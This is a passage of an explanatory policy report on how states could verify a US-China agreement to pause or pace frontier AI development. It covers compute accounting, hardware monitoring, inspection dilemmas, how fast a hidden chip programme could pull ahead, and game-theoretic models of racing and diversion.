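Instruments could give inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, which resembles an audit of a company's books. The operator declares each piece of work, and the inspectors calculate how many arithmetic operations it required. They convert this into chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour:

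chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches in practice. The inspectors then compare the result with the number of hours the chips ran, according to meters.

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the operator declares a training run of 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations. The run would have used 6 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, leaving 17 percent of the total unexplained, or 4.8 million at 50 percent, leaving a third unexplained.

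Utilisation is hard to estimate from outside because it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the chip, the task and the programming. Cautious inspectors will assume the operator is efficient, but an honest operator with inefficient software will then appear to be hiding something. The inspectors could help it improve the software, though that would give useful technology to a rival.

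Inspectors can check the declared work by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next, and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one. In a training run with 10,000 intervals, those checks would repeat only 0.6 percent of the work. The results may not match exactly even when the operator is honest, because chips introduce small random differences. Researchers have done only limited experiments on how well such checks work.

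Two kinds of device could measure what the chips are doing. Sensors record their power use or temperature, while network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between them. Technicians could add both to existing data centres, although the most informative taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Baker and colleagues think every chip might need its own device to keep margins of error small. One per rack (a cabinet of servers) would be cheaper but less precise. They give no unit price. If a device cost a hundredth as much as the chip it measured, equipping 4 million chips would cost $1.2 billion, compared with $120 billion to replace the chips.

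Scher and Thiergart also suggest a physical restriction that needs no access to code. A large training run needs fast connections between chips, whereas answering customers' questions in text works with much slower ones. Technicians could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment. It would protect the owner's secrets, but it would also stop the owner from training large models there, even ones the agreement allows.

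### How much error an agreement could tolerate

To verify pacing, inspectors have to find out how much of its compute a company uses to improve AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job, including the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible, and the model or data involved. The company converts the hours into a common unit, since a new chip does more computation per hour than an old one. Staff and AI systems then separate the jobs that make AI more capable from those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities. An outside auditor checks the results.

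In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66 percent of its compute to make AI more capable and 19 percent to serve customers when there is no pacing. With pacing, the share for making AI more capable falls to 20 percent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 percent.

They don't think the basic procedure is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but this is a projection for a proposed system. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent on capabilities might really be using 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than it declared.

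A 6 percent error would matter more between states than within one company. In a country with a million chips, it would amount to 60,000, far more than the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what it could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If the two countries had similar numbers of chips, a 6 percent error could conceal a research programme more than three times that size.

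Dean and Larsen also want the reports to become part of financial disclosures, or another channel that carries legal liability, so that executives would have a personal reason to check them. A government that broke a treaty would face no court with comparable power to penalize it.

### A data centre that both sides trust

To repeat part of a rival's training run, inspectors need the rival's models, data and code. The rival won't want to send these to a building the inspectors control, and the inspectors won't trust results produced in the rival's own building. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster that both sides help to secure. The inspectors provide the chips, guard them and run the tests. The rival supervises the work and monitors everything that leaves, so that a lot of information can go in but only a short answer, such as "compliant", can come out.

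Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to build a jointly verified data centre and install simple measuring hardware in the others. They assume, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small sites, that AI methods improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same technology for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. Their ratings vary widely between kinds of agreement and are based on judgement rather than trials.

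| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

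Harack and colleagues' assessment implies that states could not verify either a pause or a pacing agreement today, because both would regulate computation in data centres. Choussat and Khoja think states could verify both. They disagree mainly because Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect secrets, while Choussat and Khoja are willing to let inspectors see them.

There seems to be no estimate of what a jointly trusted data centre would cost, but IFP gives prices for the equipment that researchers need to develop one. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 programme on hardware mechanisms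 more broadly. Together these sums would buy about two to four racks.

The field is also short of people. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. They are trying to build systems that a government could not defeat even if it were willing to spend billions of dollars, as Scher and Thiergart assume.

Some trials have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Such tests are especially useful because they could replace the guessed error rates with measured ones. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop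 2026* to discuss how outsiders could get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still find, in the Safe AI Forum paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries need more research and testing to identify arrangements both could accept.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

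Even if monitoring instruments were free, a state might refuse to let inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms agreements that would leave everyone better off. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. For many possible agreements, no level of openness does both.

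Suppose a state could offer its rival one of three levels of access, with the following invented values.

| Access | Chance of catching a violation | Harm to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 10 percent | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 40 percent | 4 |
| Full access to sites and records | 80 percent | 9 |

If the rival insists on at least a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and the state will accept no more than 5 units of harm, they can't make a deal. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the information they collect.

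Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their calculation, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

An AI agreement could expose a state similarly. A list of data centres would help a rival choose targets, which matters especially if the agreement relies on threats of sabotage. But the list might add little to what the rival already knows, since the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Baker and colleagues also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

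What happens inside the data centres is more sensitive. An inspector who learned how the leader trains its models could take the methods home. This would speed up the follower, even though the agreement was meant to slow the race, and shorten the leader's response window. Most of the harm would fall on the leader because it has more methods worth copying. If the armed forces used the same data centres, inspectors might also learn about military plans.

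Choussat and Khoja reply that whole-lab inspection would reveal little that rivals can't already get. Employees share discoveries widely within their companies and move between companies, and foreign governments can recruit staff or break into computers. This is reasonable for AI companies as they are now, but they could improve their security, and IFP wants the US government to help them do so. An inspector's access would then give away more. The argument also doesn't apply to military secrets, which governments guard more carefully.

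### Whether privacy-preserving checks avoid the problem

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, could let inspectors test a model without seeing it or revealing the test questions to its owner. Both sides first read the program that will run the test. The owner then encrypts the model, and the inspectors encrypt the questions, so that only that program, running on a particular chip, can decrypt them. The program runs the test, and the chip adds a digital signature to show that the approved program produced the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

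In the invented example, a deal would become possible if such checks still had an 80 percent chance of catching a violation but reduced the harm from 9 to 3. That depends on both sides trusting the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the technology ready for less sensitive work on a limited scale. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology and related security features. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips could resist a capable state.

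Inspectors may need to examine a chip's design before they can trust the chip, which would reveal valuable secrets. The owner has to make sure that a sensor or network tap isn't also a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. This is easier for a power meter than for an advanced processor.

Private checks also protect better against theft than against attack. They can hide a model's contents, but inspectors must still know where the chips are and how many there are, so encryption does little for a state that mainly fears its rival will bomb its data centres.

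A short answer can't settle a dispute either. If a test result is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and finally demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some chips. They could then impose partial penalties. The investigations would reveal more about the accused state, so it would lose its privacy in a crisis, when it would most fear an attack. To make a private system acceptable, negotiators would have to agree in advance how much inspectors could see if they suspected a violation.

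### Rules that are cheap to check and expensive to obey

A blunter rule could be enforced with less information. If states agreed to build no new data centres, they could watch for construction by satellite, and inspectors wouldn't have to read code or decide what counts as AI research. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that the most robust way to stop the development of more powerful AI was to stop making the chips. He considered technical verification more complicated and less robust, and thought there was no time to look for a perfect solution.

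*How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, draws the same contrast. A government could enforce a full pause fairly simply by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A more flexible rule might reserve at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies share openly, but auditors would need extensive access inside each company to enforce it.

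A blunt rule would deprive people of AI they would otherwise have used, which is one reason IFP criticises a recently proposed American ban on data centres. If the world's compute would otherwise double every six months, as in Gan's main example, a one-year freeze would leave the world with a quarter of the compute it would have had, and a three-year freeze would leave it with one sixty-fourth. The loss of useful work would be proportionally smaller, since companies would use scarce chips for their most valuable tasks and better software would get more out of each chip.

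Chip sales give a rough idea of the money involved. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 million and 2 million H100 chips in 2024. At $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $45 billion to $60 billion, and the H100 was only one product. That is several thousand times the verification research grants they list. A ban wouldn't have destroyed all this value, because buyers would have spent the money on something else, but the sales figure also leaves out whatever the chips were worth to their users above the purchase price.

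The economic cost of a halt depends on what it stops. Suppose AI services are worth 100 this year and would be worth 200 next year, with half of the increase coming from better models and half from more chips. A ban on training would reduce next year's value by 50, a ban on both training and new chips by 100, and a complete shutdown of data centres by 200. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would preserve access to current AI applications, so it would avoid the largest of these losses. It would still delay, perhaps for decades, whatever more advanced AI might have made possible, such as new medicines. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of that delay, and people who expect more advanced AI to cause a catastrophe would count much of the delay as a benefit.

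Pacing could increase the use of AI at first. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so a company with the same chips could provide about 2.7 times as much service. But its customers would wait longer for better models.

States need detailed measurements to get that advantage, and these aren't ready yet. IFP warns that governments that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, and that without better technology "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. More spending on verification research would therefore be worthwhile even if it preserved only a small part of the AI use that a blunt rule would prevent.

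Better instruments may not permanently remove the need for blunt rules. As chips multiply and training methods improve, a forbidden project needs a smaller share of the world's compute, so it becomes easier to miss within a given margin of error. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent such projects indefinitely, and suggest using the time it provides to prepare defences against more capable AI. If preparing those defences took longer than expected, states could limit chip production or expensive research experiments, but they would again forgo useful AI.

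States could also begin with a blunt rule and relax it as monitoring instruments improved. The AI Futures Project treats a full pause as such a stopgap, and Choussat and Khoja think that human inspectors could maintain a slowdown for years while engineers developed better methods. If compute would otherwise have kept doubling every six months, a freeze on new chips that lasted for Harack and colleagues' five years would leave the world with about a thousandth of the compute it would have had. The two governments would need to decide in advance who judges when the instruments are good enough, because a state that benefited from the blunt rule could keep finding faults in them.

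## How quickly a secret programme could get ahead

Inspectors need to find a secret programme before it pulls ahead. If they take two years to find it, that is soon enough for a programme that needs ten years to pull ahead, but too late for one that needs a single year. In Gan's model, halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Evidence from late 2026 on how quickly a secret programme could advance is mixed. Leading companies train frontier models with less compute than outsiders had believed, so a cheater would have fewer chips to hide. But those companies spend far more on compute than their final training runs require, so a secret programme would be slow if it had to repeat all their research.

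### Training with less compute

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the web forum LessWrong, points out that the figure covers every stage of training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute.

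A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours if, as in the earlier example of compute accounting, each chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and reaches 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish the run in 29 days, and 10,000 chips would take nine and a half months.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for domestic regulation instead of 10²⁶. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the higher threshold could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a treaty, the lower threshold would require inspectors to notice 10,000 chips running for a month rather than 100,000. It would cover more of the dangerous work but would be much harder to check, because Scher and Thiergart expected searches for undeclared buildings to find only sites with more than about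 50,000 chips.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov thinks the effect on treaties depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows in advance.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Nesov also guesses that training methods introduced during 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If so, a developer could rebuild a model like Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that methods kept improving threefold every year and that a treaty banned any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

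| Years after signing | What a run at the limit is worth, in operations at the original efficiency | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

About two years and one month after the states sign, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed ten times as much computation at signing. Even under MIRI's much stricter ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, a lawful run could, after 4.2 years, produce a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the efficiency of training methods grew by only 50% a year, the tenfold gain would take 5.7 years.

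A treaty could slow this improvement by restricting research as well as training, and Anthropic's spending suggests the effect could be large. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments and failed attempts that lead researchers to better methods. A secret programme would need many times the compute of one training run if it had to find those methods itself, but might need little more than the run if it could get them from someone else.

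### Whether progress has sped up

Estimates of the response window usually assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its past pace. Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 cast doubt on this assumption. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

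*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast (METR's range is four to ten times). If the acceleration came from AI systems doing more of the research, a secret programme with similar systems might also move faster than past experience suggests.

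A less alarming explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it had accumulated. The data fit this account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, before the large leap to GPT-6.2. But OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

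If gw is right, the fast decline won't continue indefinitely, but it could happen again after a pause. Researchers would keep having ideas and companies would keep installing chips, but nobody would use either in a large training run. A state that broke out in the third year could use them all at once. Gan's shrinking window already accounts for the extra chips, but not for a stock of untried methods.

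Pretraining loss also does not fully measure what a cheater would gain. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Progress on broader measures of capability has not sped up as progress on loss has. To explain this gap, METR has suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

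Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers who could not improve pretraining might do more reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety risks. The problem would be worse between states, because a government could report a lawful loss while making the model far more capable in the next stage of training.

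### Starting a few months behind

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese programme that cheated today could catch up with a paused American one in around six months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also measures the American lead in research in months, but thinks it matters less than the American advantage in compute, which is about nine to one. A third country could start from Chinese models, since Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of them.

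A programme needs chips to overtake its rivals, because it has to do its own research. China is only months behind despite a ninefold shortage of compute, but its developers have been able to learn from American models as they appeared. As in Gan's model, this helps less as the gap closes. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, because extra chips will run extra AI researchers and more experiments at the same time.

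A short lag therefore means that a secret programme could easily catch up with a leader paused by a treaty, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the programme could then pull ahead. That depends on how many chips the programme has and how much it can learn from work that others do openly.

### Plan A's case for a slow cheater

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, makes the most detailed argument that a secret programme would take many years to get ahead. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The pause that Gan criticises comes late in this scenario. AI Futures Project offers the plan as a recommendation, but intends its consequences as predictions.

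In one branch, China runs a secret project with the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of that is used for AI research. The secret project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world's AI compute, and one two-hundredth of what the rest of the world was using for research.

If the project held every chip that escaped the agreement, inspectors would have to track 99.75 percent of the world's AI compute. The requirement for China's own chips would be a little easier. If China owned a tenth of the total, in line with Parrack's ratio, it would have 20 million chips, and inspectors would have to track 97.5 percent of them. Current records fall far short of that. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald (2026),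 in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Host countries could count the rented chips, and Beijing could declare the smuggled ones, but it would have to admit to having them.

A project with 500,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in six days. Plan A still predicts that the project would be slow, arguing that research itself depends on compute. If Gan's rule holds, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a project with one two-hundredth of the world's compute would work at about one fourteenth of the pace, since the square root of 200 is about 14. Research that the world could finish in a year at full speed would take the secret project about 14 years. A reader who worked through the branch also estimated a gap of about 14 years, with the agreement taking full effect in early 2030 and superintelligence arriving in about 2044.

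The authors also expect inspectors to find the project before then. They think that by 2040, technology such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving verification would make governments very confident that no secret project existed. They consider detection very likely even without such technology, though they are less sure.

Growth in lawful compute also gives compliant states some protection. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After three more years at that rate, a fixed stock of hidden chips would be one thirty-sixth of its original share of the total. The secret project would run as fast as before, but the compliant states could restart with much more compute and would have far more AI at work in their economies and armed forces.

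### The objection that the last stretch is short

The reader who arrived at 2044 also asked why the secret project should need more than ten years for one year's work. The agreement takes effect only about a year before superintelligence arrives in the scenario's racing branch, in 2031. Under the scenario's own assumptions, secret projects could see almost every new method that lawful researchers discovered. Capable AI would also become a widespread, ordinary technology under the agreement, so a project that started later would only have to make the remaining progress.

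One author replied that compute was the main reason for the delay, but accepted that the result depended on how much progress in methods the secret project could pick up. This is a main reason Plan A relies on adding chips, rather than better methods, to make lawful AI more capable.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that choice. It uses Gan's rule and assumes that the remaining work would take a year at full speed, with 100 million chips. It also assumes that published methods let the secret project get more out of each chip every year.

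| Hidden chips | Years needed if it learns nothing from published research | If published methods add 50 percent a year | If they triple efficiency every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31.6 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 500,000 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 million | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

If no research leaks to the secret project, reducing its hidden stock from 500,000 chips to 100,000 delays it by more than 17 years. If published methods triple the project's efficiency every year, the same reduction delays it by 16 months. Open research would therefore waste much of the money states spent on tracking chips. Failing to detect 5 million chips would be serious in any column of the table, and every figure would be lower if the project were closer to its goal.

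The objection is strong against a date like 2044, but it doesn't show that a secret project would win in a year. Even with 5 million chips and methods that tripled in efficiency every year, the project would need more than two years, longer than any response window in Gan's examples. It would still finish before inspectors who took three years to respond.

Anthropic's disclosure moves the estimate further towards the critics' view. A participant in the discussion with backslashN concludes that frontier models take less compute than Plan A assumed and that better methods are easier to find. Both would help a secret project, so the pause could not last as long. But the evidence that better methods are easier to find comes from a company with billions of dollars of compute for experiments. An agreement that restricted those experiments would slow the flow of new methods to everyone, including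 cheaters.

### What open research would buy

Open research might help a cheater a lot, so it needs a strong justification. The best defence of it comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence. Its author works at METR and had just spent months collecting information from AI companies about the risk of losing control of their models. The author had to justify each question in advance, wait for official replies and negotiate over what METR could publish. This process left no room for open-ended questions that might have uncovered an unexpected danger.

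Under Plan A, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can, including training code and model designs, and could repeat the experiments. Model weights and customers' data would remain protected. Outsiders could then check compliance themselves, and researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for, could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule. The same author admits that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and a large part of the American lead over China, and expects governments to settle for outside auditors.

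Some people who want to slow AI down also favour secrecy. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic fears that researchers will publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres largely ineffective. The critic would restrict what researchers may publish, require security clearances, and station Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant replies that roughly 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, so a small laboratory is unlikely to discover such a method.

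Restricting publication would keep new methods from third countries but do much less to prevent cheating by the two main parties. If Chinese and American inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient method as soon as either side found it, and each could then run it in secret. Keeping the agreement would take much more than a willingness to sign it. As another participant points out, it would survive only if both governments were so afraid of the technology that they refused to use it, even knowing that the other could.

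A narrower kind of openness could avoid some of this. An auditor can learn from a company's computing records how much compute it devotes to research without seeing its methods, but usually has to see a new method to judge whether it is dangerous. States could publish how much compute goes to research and show new methods only to a small joint group. They would lose much of the outside criticism that Planned Obsolescence values, but a cheater would learn less.

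Open research has one advantage for the compliant state, even when it also helps a cheater. A government that can see the best available methods can estimate how fast a secret programme could use them, whereas it would have to guess if the research were secret.

Plan A's preference for chips over better methods slows a project that depends on hidden chips, but it also leaves each state with an enormous declared stock that it could turn to forbidden work. Gan's window shrinks for this reason. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. A participant in the discussion would rather restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow the improvement of methods, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Hidden chips would then matter more, because 100,000 of them would be a larger share of the world total.

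### Measurements that would change the estimate

The most useful measurement would be how much research slows down when researchers have less compute. If the pace varied with the fourth root of compute rather than the square root, Plan A's secret project would need less than four years, not 14, to do a year's work. A company could investigate this by giving comparable research teams very different amounts of compute for several months. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting research on more capable AI to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. Such experiments could show whether that estimate is realistic, although a modest cut might not reveal what happens when compute is reduced to a two-hundredth.

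Governments would also need to know how fast methods improve when experiments are restricted. If efficiency still tripled every year, the window would be shorter, which would be a reason to lower the limit on training runs over time. A fixed limit could last longer if improvement slowed sharply. Pretraining loss would help to track this only if finished models were tested too.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. The share of research done by AI could shorten or lengthen the time a secret programme needs to get ahead. If AI does most of the research, the programme needs fewer scientists and can work around the clock. But it also needs chips to run its AI researchers, so a chip shortage holds it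 back more.

Figures on how companies allocate compute would help to show how much goes into discovering a method and how much into using it. If most went into discovery, a secret programme without access to the results would be slow, and states would have more reason to keep those results from spreading. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, so negotiators would need new measurements from companies already working under limits.

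## What states do when a rival appears to be ahead

Governments would have to act long before anyone had measured how fast a secret programme could advance. They would rely on intelligence reports, rumours and sightings of unexplained data centres. If these suggested that a rival was gaining a lead, even a state that wanted the agreement to last might start preparing for a race.

### How insurance comes to look like cheating

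Diversion means moving money, chips or staff from permitted work into racing while staying in the agreement. A worried government might reassign engineers from safety research to better training methods, or quietly start a training run somewhat above the limit. Its officials would think of this as insurance, because it limits the damage if the rival is cheating and they give up little if the rival is honest. But the rival's inspectors would find the same evidence as they would at the start of a breakout.

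A trust dilemma with invented payoffs shows how much confidence an agreement needs.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival complies, compliance is at least as good as racing when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

so p must be at least 2/3. Now suppose that compliance also costs 0.5 in enforcement, which a state avoids by leaving. The condition becomes

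4p − 0.5 ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

and p must be at least 5/6. Inspections that cost this much have to raise confidence as well as confirm it. A government that was 70 percent confident without them would have complied for free, but once it is paying for inspections it needs to be 83 percent confident.

With an enforcement cost of c, a state will comply only if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is at least (2 + c)/3. At a cost of 1, it must be certain. Above 1, it would rather race alone than comply, even if it knew its rival was honest, so the enforcement cost turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

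A state can also divert a little instead of leaving. Suppose, ignoring enforcement costs, that partial diversion is worth 3.7 if the rival is honest and 1 if the rival races. The state then does best to comply fully if it is more than 77 percent confident that the rival is honest, to divert if it is between 59 and 77 percent confident, and to race if it is less confident than that. The option to divert keeps some nervous states in the agreement, but it also tempts states that would otherwise have complied fully.

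The danger comes from the rival's reaction. Suppose the rival is 80 percent confident that the first state is not planning a breakout, and complies fully until its inspectors find signs of diversion. It believes that a state planning a breakout would leave such signs 90 percent of the time, and that a merely nervous state would leave them 30 percent of the time. Its confidence should then fall to 57 percent, low enough for it to race, even though neither state wanted a race and the inspectors did their job correctly.

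Negotiators could reduce this danger by letting each state keep a declared reserve of chips and staff, ready to restart frontier work. A nervous state would then have less reason to keep a secret one. A declared reserve would also remove the restart delay that makes Gan's agreement fail earlier, though it would give a cheater a head start.

A state trying to catch up may take resources from safety research, which uses many of the same people and chips as the rest of AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would divert time and money from safety research and make governments more secretive. Officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind unacceptable.

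*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Once five rounds had been played, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

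Players in the experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so on the previous move. In the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and lost statistical significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful and that players' general attitudes to risk would matter. All these findings came from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides. The experiment modestly supports the idea that people respond more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the danger.

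### Whether it helps to know where the rival stands

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that telling each state how far the other has got can make a race more dangerous, even though this is the natural remedy if misplaced fear causes diversion.

In their model, each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A team gains a lot by cutting safety when μ is small, but capability matters more as μ grows.

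For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

| μ | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. Such a team wins only if the other team is also weak, which is fairly unlikely when μ is large. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from a close race. With hostility at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes no risk. Full information is therefore a concern in the case of the United States and China, which are only months apart in AI research.

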